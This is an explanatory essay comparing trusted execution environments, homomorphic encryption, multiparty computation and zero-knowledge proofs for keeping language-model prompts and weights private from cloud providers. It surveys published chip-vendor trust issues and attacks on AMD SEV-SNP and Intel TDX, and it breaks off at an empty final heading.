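# Hardware trust and cryptographic trust for protecting AI computation

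## What has to be protected, and from whom

Most organisations that use a large language model send their text to be processed on computers they do not own. Researchers are looking for ways to prevent the data centre's operator from reading the text, copying the model or falsifying the answer. One broad approach is to run the computation inside a processor built to keep out even the machine's owner. The other uses cryptography, either to transform the data before the customer sends it, so that the operator never holds it in readable form, or to have the operator prove mathematically what it computed. Both approaches still require the customer to trust something, which is the chip and its manufacturer for hardware, and for cryptography the difficulty of certain mathematical problems and sometimes the assumption that certain companies are not conspiring.

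### Data in use

Ordinary encryption protects data well in storage and in transit across a network, but not while a processor is using it. *A Technical Analysis of Confidential Computing* (2022), from an industry group called the Confidential Computing Consortium, calls these three states data at rest, data in transit, and data in use. A processor cannot do useful arithmetic on numbers that a conventional cipher has scrambled, so the server decrypts them first and keeps the readable version in memory while the work lasts. Whoever controls the operating system can read or change that memory. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), in *confidential computing*, describes the risk that unauthorised people will access and modify data while a cloud service processes it in clear text. According to Popa (2024), in *Confidential Computing or Cryptographic Computing?*, many data breaches happen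 while data is decrypted for processing, some caused by outside hackers and some by insiders.

The gap is hard to avoid with a language model. The model computes its answer by multiplying the numbers that encode the prompt by its weights, the parameters it learned in training, through layer after layer. The largest models have hundreds of billions to a few trillion weights. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design paper by the AI security company Pattern Labs and the AI developer Anthropic, concludes that the computation needs full access to the inputs, the outputs and the weights. The paper sets aside computing on encrypted values as too immature for AI at scale.

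### The hospital, company A and company B

Suppose a hospital summarizes its patient notes by sending them to a language model that company A trained and owns. Company A runs the model on graphics processors (GPUs) that it rents from company B, a cloud provider. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe the same three roles, which they call data owner, model owner and service provider, and let each party regard the other two as possible attackers. The hospital wants to keep its notes from both companies. Company A wants to keep the model's weights from the hospital and company B. Company B wants to host the service and assure the other two that it cannot see the notes or the weights.

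The notes and their summaries are the most obvious things to protect. *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek, Copik and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of stolen health records that a cloud-hosted model processes for insurance. Even if the thief only used the records to train another model, outsiders could question that model and reconstruct names, addresses and full medical histories. The paper lists the cloud provider, the administrators of its machines, and other customers whose programs share those machines as possible thieves. An outsider who has broken into company B belongs on the list too, since a successful intruder has the same powers as the legitimate administrator. The notes may also need protection from company A, though this is less obvious. The hospital wants company A's model to process the notes, but that doesn't mean it wants company A's staff to be able to read them.

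The model's weights also need protection. Chrapek and colleagues put the cost of training and fine-tuning a model at tens of millions of dollars, and anyone who copies the finished weights gets the result without paying for it. In the rented data centre, the likely thief is somebody at company B. If company A instead installed its model in the hospital's own server room, an arrangement that Pattern Labs and Anthropic also consider, it would have to guard against the hospital.

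The correctness of the answer gets less attention, perhaps because its failure is so hard to see. Wang (2026), in *NanoZK*, describes a provider who advertises one model but secretly runs a cheaper one, lowers the numerical precision of the weights to save computing time, or returns a stored answer. The hospital would still receive a fluent summary. Only contracts deter this at present, and the simple technical remedies do not help much. *FlashProve-Next* (2026), a design for verifying the answers of commercial AI services, points out that a signed receipt proves little because the party that signs it is the one under suspicion. It also notes that running the same query again exposes cheating only if the checker has the weights, the full text that went into the model and the random seed behind the answer, and a customer of a closed model has no access to the weights.

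Secrecy and correctness are independent. A computation can be perfectly secret and still return a wrong answer, and an operator who has read the whole note can return an answer that is provably right.

### What "trusted" means

In security engineering, a trusted component is one whose failure can break the protection, whether or not it deserves anyone's confidence. A trust assumption is a condition that must hold for the protection to work and that the user generally cannot check. For example, users may have to assume that nobody has extracted the secret key from a chip, or that two cloud providers will not compare what they hold.

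The parts of a system that have to behave correctly make up its trusted computing base, or TCB. The glossary of NIST, the US standards agency, defines it as the "totality of protection mechanisms within a computer system", including hardware, firmware and software, that enforce a security policy. If company B runs the model in the ordinary way, the TCB for the hospital's notes includes company B's operating system, the hypervisor that divides each machine among customers, and all the software with privileged access to either. A flaw in any of these can expose the notes. Popa points out that a larger TCB gives attackers more to target and is harder for its developers to secure.

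Cryptographers also distinguish parties by how badly they may behave. A semi-honest (or "honest-but-curious") party follows the prescribed procedure but keeps everything it sees and tries to learn from it. A malicious party may deviate in any way it likes. If company B runs the software it agreed to run, but one of its administrators studies the contents of memory, that is semi-honest behaviour. If company B swaps in different software, it is malicious. Protection against semi-honest parties helps with accidental leaks and snooping employees, but it does not stop a company from saving money by running a smaller model, because that departs from the procedure.

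### Two families, four techniques

Popa divides the field into cryptographic computing, which consists of homomorphic encryption and secure multiparty computation, and confidential computing, which relies on protected regions of hardware. Popa co-founded Opaque Systems, which sells software for the hardware approach, so the article's recommendations call for some care, though its classification does not. The article includes zero-knowledge proofs only as an addition to homomorphic encryption. They belong on the cryptographic side because their strength comes from mathematics, but they serve a different purpose from the other two techniques.

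A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a region of a processor, or a whole virtual machine, that the hardware isolates from the operator's own software. The Confidential Computing Consortium defines it as an environment in which unauthorised parties cannot view or alter the data inside, or alter the code that works on it. Unauthorised parties include the host's operating system, its administrators and the machine's owner. Popa explains that a unit in the processor usually encrypts data as it leaves for main memory and decrypts it when it returns. An administrator who inspects the memory therefore finds only ciphertext, while the processor core works on plain data at close to its normal speed. The chip can also issue an attestation, a signed report of what software it loaded, which a customer such as a hospital can check before sending anything. Language models also need this protection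 on the GPU, so some GPUs, including Nvidia's H100, have their own TEE, and data travels from the processor to the GPU in encrypted form.

Homomorphic encryption (HE) lets a server compute on ciphertexts without decrypting them. If *x* is the note and *f* is the model, the hospital sends Enc(*x*), the server computes Enc(*f*(*x*)), and the hospital, which alone holds the secret key, decrypts the result. A scheme that can do this for any function *f* is "fully" homomorphic. *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents a fully homomorphic implementation of a real language model, Llama 3 8B. The customer's computer turns the prompt into numbers and encrypts them, and the server carries the ciphertexts through all 32 layers with no further help from the customer. Some facts about the prompt remain visible, such as its length, which the paper treats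 as public. Company B would therefore know how long each patient's note was, but not what it said.

In secure multiparty computation (MPC), several parties compute a result together without seeing each other's inputs. For language models, the parties are usually two servers under separate management. The hospital splits each number in its encoded note into two shares that look random on their own. Suppose the number is 140 and all arithmetic wraps around at 1,000. The hospital picks 613 at random for the first server and sends 527 to the second. The shares add up to 1,140, which wraps around to 140. To add two hidden numbers, each server adds the shares it has. To multiply them, the servers have to exchange messages. *FuseFSS* (Ma, Li and Schmid, 2026) works in this setting and lists medical notes among the inputs it could protect. The protection depends on non-collusion, the assumption that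 the servers do not pool their shares. *Good-Enough LLM Obfuscation (GELO)* (2026) calls this the fundamental security assumption of MPC. The hospital can also be one of the two parties itself, with the model's server as the other. *General Linear-Layer Algorithms for Privacy-Preserving Transformer Inference* (2026) uses this arrangement and aims to keep the server from learning the input and the customer from learning the weights.

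A zero-knowledge proof (ZK proof) shows that someone carried out a computation correctly, without revealing anything else about its secret inputs. For a language model, the provider is the prover, and the customer or an auditor is the verifier. The provider first publishes a commitment to its weights, a short string that ties it to one particular set of weights without disclosing them. It then sends a proof with every answer. *Hollow-LLM Attack* (2026) explains that an accepted proof establishes only that some set of weights matches the commitment and, with the declared architecture, turns this prompt into this output. The proof does not establish that those weights belong to the model the provider advertised. Wang proposes a trusted public registry of model commitments to address this.

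### What each technique leaves open

The hospital might suppose that these are four strengths of the same medicine. They treat different complaints.

Homomorphic encryption protects the notes from both companies, but it normally doesn't protect company A's weights. In the system that Fan and colleagues built, the server holds the weights unencrypted, and they state that protecting those weights is not among their aims. *Static Bootstrap Placement for Encrypted Language Model Decoding* (2026) starts from the same arrangement. If company B's GPUs do the work, company B therefore gets the weights unless they are encrypted too. According to *Efficient Decoding Methods for Language Models on Encrypted Data* (2025), whether to encrypt them depends on whether the model's owner is willing to share the model with the server, and the choice affects speed.

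Basic HE also doesn't check the result. The server could run a different model on the ciphertexts, and the hospital would decrypt the outcome with no sign that anything was wrong. *Cryptanalysis on Lightweight Verifiable Homomorphic Encryption* (2025) observes that most research on HE assumes a semi-honest server. HE depends on the server altering ciphertexts in meaningful ways, which the usual tools for detecting tampering are designed to prevent, so those tools are difficult to add. Popa's remedy is to add zero-knowledge proofs, which require heavy computation.

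Whether MPC protects the integrity of a computation depends on the protocol, which is why sources appear to disagree about it. Chrapek and colleagues write that neither HE nor MPC can deal with attacks on integrity, whereas Popa credits MPC with protection against malicious parties. Ma and colleagues assume that at most one of their two servers is corrupt and that even this one follows the protocol, so their system does not check the answer. Other protocols do withstand malicious parties, but have more overhead. Wang also objects that MPC gives an outside auditor no evidence of which model ran. Ma and colleagues treat the weights as public by default, but their method also works when the servers hold them only as shares.

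Unlike HE, a zero-knowledge proof lets the hospital check the answer, but the prover has to run the model on the unencrypted note. The proof also hides the weights from the hospital. Wang states that *NanoZK* hides nothing in the prompt from the provider. If the prover runs on rented GPUs without further protection, company B can also see the prompt and the weights.

The TEE comes closest to covering everything, provided that both the program inside it and the chip can be trusted. The program handles the notes and the weights in readable form. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that if company A wrote the program and nobody else can inspect it, the hospital cannot be sure that it does not pass the notes on, and has to trust company A after all. *FlashProve-Next* says that attestation moves the trust to the vendor's root keys and firmware and to the chip's resistance to side channels (leaks through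 such things as timing or power use). Wang therefore grades the TEE's check on the computation as partial.

For the hospital's request, with company B's machines doing the work, the techniques compare as follows.

| Technique | Who learns the prompt and answer, besides the hospital | Who learns the weights, besides company A | Is the result checked? |
|---|---|---|---|
| TEE | Nobody, if the chip holds and the program inside does not pass them on | Nobody, on the same conditions | Partly: attestation identifies the software, on the chip vendor's authority |
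| HE, basic form | Nobody, though the length of the prompt is visible | Company B, which normally holds them in the clear | No |
| MPC, two servers | Nobody, unless the two servers pool their shares | Everyone if the weights are public; nobody if the servers hold them as shares and do not collude | Only in protocols designed for malicious parties |
| ZK proof | Company A as prover, and company B as its host | Company B as host, but not the hospital | Yes, against the weights to which company A committed |

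## Trusting the chip vendor

Before the hospital sends patient notes to a TEE on company B's machines, its software checks an attestation. This check replaces trust in company B with trust in whoever made the chips. A language model usually runs on chips from two makers. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025) explains that Nvidia's GPU protection needs a confidential virtual machine on the main processor, provided by a technology such as Intel's TDX or AMD's SEV-SNP. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes the evidence on an Intel machine as an Intel report on the virtual machine and an Nvidia report on the GPU. Both chips handle the notes in readable form, so a false report about either chip is enough to expose the notes.

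### From the factory to the first prompt

The evidence starts with a secret key that the manufacturer burns into each chip. Gu and colleagues found that on an Nvidia H100 this key is unique and permanent, and that only one security processor inside the GPU can read it. Intel also burns a secret key into each processor, but keeps a copy. *Key Derivation*, a set of third-party notes on Intel's older SGX technology, says that a secure offline facility generates a "root provisioning key" for each processor and that Intel stores all of these keys in a database. TDX reuses SGX's attestation machinery. Intel uses the stored keys to recognise its own processors when they request a certificate, so a dishonest employee who copied the database could request one while posing as a genuine processor. Intel support staff say that the company does not keep the other fused key, the root seal key, but customers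 have to take this on trust. heise online's *Intel encryption technology SGX* reports that Intel no longer publishes any documentation on the root provisioning key.

When company B switches the machine on, the chip loads its firmware in stages and does two things with each stage. It checks the vendor's signature and refuses to run code without one, which is known as secure boot. It also records what it loaded, which is known as measured boot. To make the record, the chip computes a hash (a short fingerprint) of each component and folds it into a register:

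new value = H(old value, H(component))

Since every value depends on all the earlier ones, software that loads later cannot erase the trace of what loaded before it.

Secure boot stops company B from installing its own firmware, but it doesn't stop the vendor. Nvidia could sign firmware that copies out the GPU's memory, and its GPUs would run it. Nvidia might do this for its own reasons or because a government ordered it to.

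AMD was careless at the same step. Its Zen processors check a signature on microcode, the low-level code that controls how a processor carries out instructions. Openwall (2025) traces a flaw in that check to CMAC, a function whose protection depends on a secret key. *AMD Microcode Signature Verification Vulnerability* (Bachmeyer, 2025) quotes Google's researchers, who discovered that AMD had used an example key printed in a NIST publication and had reused it from Zen 1 until at least Zen 4. An administrator of the machine, whom SEV-SNP is supposed to keep out, could therefore load malicious microcode. AMD rated the flaw 7.2 out of 10 for severity and issued a fix. A confidential virtual machine can confirm from the attestation report that its host has installed the fix.

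Next, the chip produces a signed report. It includes a random number sent by whoever is checking the chip, so that nobody can pass off an old report as new. An H100's report has 64 records, each with the hash of a piece of firmware or a configuration setting. The GPU signs the report with an attestation key, which it derives from its factory secret and measurements of its firmware. According to *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful* (Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues, 2026), AMD's processors also tie the key to the firmware, deriving it from secrets unique to the chip and the version of the trusted components.

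A signature is of little use until the hospital knows whose key made it, which it learns from a chain of certificates. Nvidia's chain has five, which lead from the attestation key through the individual GPU, the facility that provisioned it and the GPU model to Nvidia's root certificate. Gu and colleagues describe how a program inside the confidential virtual machine checks them. The program uses its own stored copy of the root certificate, in case the one on the machine has been tampered with, and checks with an Nvidia service whether Nvidia has revoked any of the others. It then downloads lists of correct hashes, also from Nvidia, and compares them with the report. Nvidia supplies the key, the certificates, the revocation answers and the correct hashes, so if it signed altered firmware, it could add the new hash to the list and the comparison would succeed.

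A dishonest vendor could also fake a chip entirely. Gloria Z (2026), in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, notes that anyone who holds a chip's key, or can certify a new one, can in principle produce valid reports of any measurements. The vendor would create a key in ordinary software, certify it as belonging to a new GPU, and sign the report the hospital expects. Whoever ran the fake could read everything, since nothing would be isolated. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, states that nothing in the protocol rules this out if a manufacturer colludes with a spy agency. It adds that such a fake would not necessarily let the agency decrypt a TEE that is already running. The forger would have to get the hospital to connect to the fake, which would require company B's help or control of the network.

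(Attackers can sometimes forge reports without the vendor, as De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues did in *DDRop* (2026) with a device on the memory bus of an Intel server.)

Company A can keep its weights encrypted on company B's disks and have a key service release the decryption key only to a TEE with the right attestation, as Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend. All Systems Go!'s *Disk encryption using attestation for Confidential VMs* (2026) describes a similar key broker for the disk of a confidential virtual machine. A false certificate would do company A the most damage at this step, because an attacker would need only one forged report to get the key to the whole model, and revoking the certificate afterwards would not make the weights secret again.

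The notes and weights still have to travel from the processor to the GPU, over a connection that company B could tap. The driver inside the virtual machine and a control processor on the GPU agree on a master secret and use it to derive separate keys for different kinds of traffic (44 keys on an H100). The sender encrypts the data and puts it in unprotected memory that both sides can reach. The receiver then decrypts it into its own protected memory, so the host has access only to the ciphertext. Blackwell, the generation after the H100, also encrypts the links between GPUs, which matters for models too large for one GPU.

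Gu and colleagues tested the processor-to-GPU link on a single H100. Nvidia's software encrypted the contents of commands but left much of the surrounding bookkeeping readable. A malicious host could alter some of it to reorder, repeat or drop commands, and could estimate the size of some transfers from their duration. None of these weaknesses reveals the text of a note. A vendor can overlook such weaknesses in a complicated product, and Gu and colleagues reported them to Nvidia. They could not reach a conclusion about the path used by CUDA, Nvidia's software for running programs on its GPUs, because the relevant code is closed.

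### Why the customer cannot inspect the chip

Gu and colleagues, most of whom work at IBM Research, had the hardware but still had to guess at much of its design. Nvidia publishes only high-level descriptions, and its patents give more detail but are worded broadly enough to cover many possible designs. The sources also conflict about which of the GPU's processors produces the attestation report, with a talk at an Nvidia conference indicating a different one from the patents. The researchers also read about 4.2 million locations in the H100's control area from outside, as an attacker on the host might. In confidential mode, nearly all of them returned zero, but 1,042 still returned other values. Nobody outside Nvidia knows what most of those locations do, and Gu and colleagues ask the company to explain why they need to stay visible.

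The hospital is in a worse position, since the chip sits in company B's building and taking it apart would probably destroy it. Even a complete set of drawings wouldn't show whether the factory had followed them. Bellemare (2024), in *Research Directions for Verifiable Crypto-Physically Secure TEEs*, separates the belief that the vendor designed the chip securely from the belief that the factory built it to that design, since either the designer or the manufacturer can insert a secret function. The user also has to believe that nobody learned the root key during production and that the vendor doesn't know the attestation keys. Academic work often assumes all this. *A Holistic Approach for Trustworthy Distributed Systems with WebAssembly and TEEs* (2023) treats Intel as trusted because Intel puts the keys into the hardware, but this only explains why users depend on Intel's honesty and gives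 no evidence of it.

### What a valid report leaves unproved

If the vendor is honest and the chip works, the hospital knows the hash of the software the machine loaded, but not whether that software passes the hospital's notes to company A.

To learn more, someone has to read the source code and confirm that it produces the program with that hash. Gloria Z recommends reproducible builds, in which anyone can compile the published code and get an identical result, but notes that few projects achieve them. Even then, if the measurement omits a start-up option that can switch on logging, two machines with the same hash may treat the notes differently. Gloria Z reports that an audit of WhatsApp's private AI system by the security firm Trail of Bits heavily emphasized gaps of this kind. The measurement also covers only the machine's state at launch, so an attacker who later breaks into the running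 system may be able to change programs that the chip has already measured.

The report also doesn't prove that the hospital is talking to the machine that produced it. The hospital connects over TLS, the protocol that secures ordinary web traffic. A TLS connection begins with a handshake, in which the two sides agree on secret keys for encrypting what they send and the server proves its identity. Attested TLS adds the chip's report to this procedure. Several products deliver the report during the handshake. To tie it to the connection, their servers put a value from the handshake into a free field of the report before the chip signs it.

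Sardar, Dubeyko and Jacquet (2026), in *Intra-handshake.fail (CVE-2026-33697)*, tested seven choices for this value using ProVerif, a program that searches a mathematical model of a protocol for attacks. The choices included a random number from the client, the server's temporary public key and several combinations. All seven were open to a relay attack, in which an attacker relays a genuine report from a genuine TEE to the hospital, which then sends its notes to the attacker.

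The difficulty of the attack depends on which value the report contains. If it contains only the client's random number, the attacker can forward the number to the genuine machine and return the answer. If it contains the server's public key, the attacker also needs the matching private key. Securitricks' *CVE-2026-33697* (2026), which reproduces the official description of the flaw in a product called Cocos AI, includes this requirement. The private key might leak through a software bug, or someone outside the TEE might have supplied it. It might also be guessable. Sardar and colleagues mention a fault in AMD's Zen 5 processors, where some random-number instructions could return poor values while signalling success, though they don't claim that it broke any attested-TLS product.

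Sardar and colleagues attribute the problem to timing. The report arrives before the server has proved who it is, so the report is tied to an unknown party. They found that a report sent during the handshake cannot be bound to the keys that later protect the client's data, and they recommend sending it after the handshake.

They first told a vendor in October 2025, and the flaw received a public severity score of 7.5 out of 10 in March 2026. Besides Cocos AI, it affects Edgeless Systems' Contrast and Meta's Private Processing system for WhatsApp, according to SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026). A draft internet standard had the same weakness, and its authors withdrew it in July. In September, Sardar and colleagues still listed Contrast and Meta's system as vulnerable. Later that month, OffSeq's *Contrast before 1.16.0 is susceptible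 to remote attestation relay attacks* (2026) limited the warning to versions before 1.16.0, which suggests that 1.16.0 contains a fix.

Anjuna's *The Attested TLS Flaw Is Real* argues that the researchers broke one way of building the protocol and left the hardware and remote attestation intact, despite headlines declaring the core of confidential computing broken. Anjuna sells confidential-computing software and has an obvious interest in this reading, but it's right about where the fault lies. Software updates can repair the fault without new chips, though they would not have helped a hospital whose notes had already gone to the wrong machine. *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (2026) proposes a repair in which the customer's computer withholds all its data until it has verified that the server's part of the key exchange came from inside the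 protected machine.

### Reputation and state pressure

Better protocols don't remove the need to trust the vendor, so it matters how far Intel, AMD and Nvidia deserve that trust. The case for trusting them rests mostly on their self-interest. They sell to banks, governments and competing cloud companies, and would lose a great deal if customers caught them forging certificates. Gloria Z adds that demand for private AI products gives companies a financial reason to fix the weaknesses in TEEs. None of the three vendors is publicly known to have certified a chip that didn't exist.

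This is a good argument against the idea that Nvidia would spy on a hospital for profit, because the notes are worth very little to Nvidia compared with its chip business. But spying would only hurt Nvidia's reputation if customers discovered it, and a hospital can't tell a certificate for a fake chip from any other. The absence of known cases is therefore weaker evidence than it sounds. Companies also don't always act in their own interest. AMD used a published example key through several generations of processors. And employees' interests may differ from their company's. Bellemare quotes a warning that a single malicious employee can compromise a component that may end up in many products.

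State pressure is the more serious objection. A company may have no lawful way to refuse a secret order, and it can expect the government to help keep the secret. Intel, AMD and Nvidia are all American, so one government has authority over all three. If that government can also order company B to redirect a customer's traffic, it has both things a fake chip requires. Sardar (2026) argues in *Confidential Computing and Digital Sovereignty* that Europe cannot have digital sovereignty while it depends on chip makers elsewhere. A spokesperson for Germany's cybersecurity agency, the BSI, told The Register that confidential computing "alone cannot satisfy the requirements for digital sovereignty".

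The problem is harder to avoid because so few companies make the chips. A hospital that distrusts one processor maker can switch to the other, but both are subject to the same government, and a service built on Nvidia's GPUs depends on Nvidia whichever processor it uses. Using two vendors in one machine requires trusting both, because either can expose the data on its own. Gloria Z thinks relying only on vendors from one country would probably be unacceptable for verifying an international treaty.

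### Open designs, public logs and physical keys

One response is to publish the design. OpenTitan and Caliptra are open designs for a root of trust, the part of a chip that guards its keys and checks its first firmware. Gloria Z notes that some open designs are already in commercial products, including Chromebooks. Bellemare appeals to Auguste Kerckhoffs's 1883 principle that a security system should remain safe even if the enemy obtains its design. Publishing also lets more people read the design, and they would probably have caught a mistake like AMD's sooner.

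But an open root of trust covers only a small part of a processor or GPU, and the circuits that isolate and encrypt memory can still be closed. Open manufacturing is also far behind, as the open process kits that Bellemare lists are for features of 90 to 180 nanometres, too large for a modern AI chip. A published design also doesn't show that the chip in company B's rack matches it. Researchers have used electron microscopes to find circuits secretly added to a chip, but such methods can destroy the chip, so a buyer would have to test a random sample and infer that the rest had not been altered. X-ray methods that leave the chip intact are at an early stage.

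Public logs cover software. Unmitigated Risk, a security blog, describes how Apple publishes every production build of its Private Cloud Compute service in a transparency log and customers' devices connect only to servers whose measurements match an entry. This makes it hard to give one targeted user a special version without leaving public evidence. The log doesn't protect against a fake chip, which can report any measurement listed there. To detect fake chips, the log would have to list chips too. Bellemare suggests a public record of the keys of chips that have passed inspection. Customers could then reject any key not on the record, but they would have to trust the inspectors.

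A third proposal is to derive the key from tiny differences between transistors, which are never exactly alike even when their design is the same. A physically unclonable function, or PUF, is a circuit that turns these differences into a number, from which the chip can regenerate the same key every time it starts. The manufacturer doesn't choose the key and can't predict it, so it doesn't need a database of secrets like Intel's. Simple PUFs are already common in small connected devices. Heat and ageing disturb a PUF's output, so the chip has to correct errors. Researchers have also read the key from one type of PUF with an electron microscope.

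A PUF can keep the vendor from knowing a real chip's key, but somebody still has to certify that a given public key belongs to a real chip, and a dishonest vendor could certify a key it had generated in software. Gloria Z's suggestion that PUFs could remove the need to trust the vendor over where keys come from therefore seems too hopeful. Bellemare also points out that a PUF doesn't show that the rest of the chip follows its design, unless the key depends on the entire circuit.

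Requiring a second signature from someone other than the vendor may be more practical. *TEE Anchor* (2026) proposes that an organisation vouch for the machines it runs, mainly as a defence against physical attacks and relays. The same check would make a fake chip harder to use, because the forger would need the organisation's endorsement as well as the vendor's certificate. If the organisation is company B, however, the hospital must again trust company B for part of its protection. A government with power over both the vendor and the organisation could also still obtain both signatures.

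## Trusting that the chip is unbroken and untouched

Even if nobody at Intel, AMD or Nvidia has misused a key, the hospital's notes are safe only as long as company B cannot defeat the TEE with software and nobody has tampered with the server's hardware. Researchers have demonstrated both kinds of attack on current processors. Most of these attacks target the confidential virtual machine on the main processor, not the GPU, but they can still expose the hospital's notes and usually company A's weights, because both pass through that virtual machine on their way to the GPU.

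### Speculative execution, from SGX to SEV-SNP

The first widely publicised attacks on TEEs hit Intel's SGX, which protects part of a single program rather than a whole virtual machine. Many exploited speculative execution, in which a modern processor saves time by predicting which instructions will come next and starting on them early. If the prediction is wrong, the processor discards the results, but the data it handled can leave traces in the cache, the small, fast memory inside the processor. An attacker can often reconstruct the data by timing later operations.

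In 2018, researchers used an attack called Foreshadow to read SGX's protected memory and extract an attestation key. That key would have let them sign a report for any software. Intel issued microcode updates and changed the design of later chips, but researchers kept finding related leaks, including Downfall, which affected SGX in 2023.

AMD's processors have the same kind of problem. *SKYFALL*, by a team from ETH Zurich and Google, describes how a hypervisor can recover data that a confidential virtual machine has left in the cache. The attack exploits gaps in the fixes for leaks that AMD disclosed in July 2025. According to The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026), the team recovered a disk-encryption key from a test machine. They had altered that machine to pause while the key was in the processor's registers, but they say a real attacker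 could use a known technique to step through the virtual machine's execution until the key appeared. A stolen disk key would expose company A's weights, which are stored encrypted on company B's disks. AMD lists microcode against Skyfall dated 12 August 2026 and planned to send server makers the accompanying firmware in November.

### AMD's interconnect

The most damaging recent software attacks don't depend on speculative execution. An AMD server processor consists of several smaller chips joined by an interconnect called Infinity Fabric, which carries data between the processor cores, the memory and the attached devices. One component, a small security processor, enforces SEV-SNP and produces the attestation reports. It sets up a table that records who owns each page of memory and what they may do with it. This table is the main barrier between the hypervisor and the customer's virtual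 machine.

None of this works unless the security processor's reads and writes reach the right place. *Overview of Interconnect Corruption Attacks (XCA)* explains how that can fail. AMD designed the interconnect for performance and flexibility, when everyone trusted the hypervisor and the BIOS (the firmware that starts the machine) to configure it correctly. SEV-SNP trusts neither, but both can still change the configuration. Company B can therefore interfere with the path between the security processor and the memory where that processor keeps its records.

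Researchers at ETH Zurich have found four ways to do so:

- Schlüter, Wech and Shinde (2026), in *FABRICKED*, prevented the ownership table from receiving its proper starting values, which left the hypervisor free to edit it.
- Giersfeld, Schlüter and Shinde (2026), in *BREAKFAST*, got the security processor to change protected settings on the hypervisor's behalf.
- Schlüter and Shinde (2026), in *Staleus*, made the security processor work from an out-of-date view of memory.
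- *Mior* (2026) interferes with the setting-up of the table again, through a flaw unrelated to Fabricked.

All four attacks give the host access to the virtual machine's memory through a debug mode. To troubleshoot, a customer can create a virtual machine in this mode, which lets the host read and write its memory. Production machines leave the mode off, and the attestation report records the setting. Schlüter and colleagues switched it on after the customer had checked the report. The security processor then decrypted the customer's memory whenever the host requested it.

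All four can also falsify attestation. In Fabricked, the attacker starts the approved software and records its measurement, then starts a malicious version and substitutes the approved measurement for the real one. The security processor signs the result with a genuine AMD key. If company B did this to the hospital, the signature, the certificates and the hash would all be correct, and the hospital would send its notes to software that company B had written.

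| Attack | Access needed | Processors tested | Results in tests | AMD's response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricked | Hypervisor and BIOS | Zen 5 | Memory opened in 1.59 milliseconds on average; every forged report succeeded | Firmware fixes from November 2025 |
| BreakFAST | Hypervisor | Zen 4 and Zen 5 | Succeeded every time, in 1 to 25 milliseconds | Acknowledged the findings and assigned two vulnerability numbers |
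| Staleus | Hypervisor | Zen 4 and Zen 5 | Succeeded every time | Accepted the flaw as in scope and issued an advisory |
| Mior | Hypervisor, BIOS and a plug-in device such as a graphics card | Zen 5 | Succeeded in all 1,000 attempts | Security firmware dated August 2026; firmware for server makers planned for December |

Company B has nearly all this access because it runs the hypervisor and can usually replace the BIOS. The extra device that Mior requires is hardly an obstacle, since servers for language models normally contain several graphics processors. An intruder who had taken over the hypervisor could use BreakFAST or Staleus without further access, but would also need to get into the BIOS to use the other two.

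One practical objection to the Fabricked attack is that some motherboards refuse any BIOS without the manufacturer's signature. Schlüter and colleagues had to choose a board that accepts modified firmware. They reply that SEV-SNP takes no part in the signature check and doesn't count the motherboard's maker as trusted. Cloud providers also often have their own custom motherboards, so the required signature might be their own. The team did not try the attack on a rented cloud machine, partly because faulty firmware could have disabled it permanently. They also had no suitable board for testing Zen 3 or Zen 4.

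The attacks remove the extra protection that customers choose SEV-SNP for. They don't make an ordinary virtual machine any less safe, because its owner has to trust the host anyway.

### AMD's fixes and severity scores

AMD treated these software flaws as its responsibility. Its notice on Fabricked, *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* (2026), describes the flaw as affecting some Zen 5 products, but also lists new firmware for older server processors. It gives the minimum firmware version that a customer should look for in the attestation report. This check is useful because Fabricked replaces the measurement of the customer's software but does not change the version of AMD's firmware, and AMD derives the signing key partly from that version. A hospital that insists on recent firmware should therefore be able to reject a machine that company B has not updated.

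The severity scores deserve less confidence. AMD gave Fabricked 5.9 out of 10, rating its impact on integrity as high and on confidentiality as none, although Schlüter and colleagues could read everything in the virtual machine's memory. The scoring system also lowers the score when an attacker needs administrator privileges. That deduction suits an ordinary computer, whose administrator could read the data anyway, but not SEV-SNP, which is designed to keep the administrator out.

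The same thing happened with another attack, described in *StackWarp* by Zhang, Hornetz and colleagues. It lets a malicious hypervisor corrupt a confidential virtual machine's stack pointer, the value a running program uses to keep its place in memory. AMD's *SEV-SNP Guest Stack Pointer Corruption Vulnerability* rates it 3.2 under one version of the scoring system and 4.6 under a newer one. A hospital that prioritised updates by these scores would put some of the most relevant flaws near the bottom of its list.

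Another difficulty, as Schlüter and colleagues point out, is that cloud providers have to hear of a flaw before their customers do, because providers install the patches, but in confidential computing the provider may be the attacker. Schlüter's team told AMD about Fabricked on 3 August 2025. AMD released firmware for its main server processors between 26 November and 15 December, and published its notice the following April. For several months, company B could have known how to open the hospital's virtual machine while the hospital had no reason to suspect a flaw.

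It isn't clear that such flaws are running out. *RMPocalypse* (2025) had already broken SEV-SNP on every processor generation that supports it, Zen 3 to Zen 5, by attacking the same ownership table. Fabricked, BreakFAST, Staleus and Mior followed within about a year. The ETH Zurich overview warns that the interconnect's configuration spans dozens of components, and that nobody can exhaustively test or formally verify their interactions at that scale. AMD can repair each flaw as it appears, but a customer who chooses SEV-SNP today should expect more of them.

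Intel's TDX has a better record against this kind of attack. Staleus does not apply to it because Intel doesn't rely on a separate security processor the way AMD does. But Intel's design is harder to study. Schlüter and colleagues wanted to examine how Intel checks its interconnect but soon gave up because the mechanism is proprietary and undocumented. They turned to AMD partly because it publishes more of its code. Google's Project Zero considered a malicious BIOS in its review of TDX and found no weakness, but it also complained about missing specifications and source code.

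Researchers also broke some of TDX's protections in 2024 with attacks named Heckler and TDXdown. *Chipmaker Patch Tuesday* (Kovacs, 2026) reports critical flaws in Intel's TDX software among more than 200 vulnerabilities that Intel and AMD disclosed that November. The shorter list of attacks on Intel's interconnect is some evidence in its favour, but not strong evidence.

### Why server memory gave up freshness

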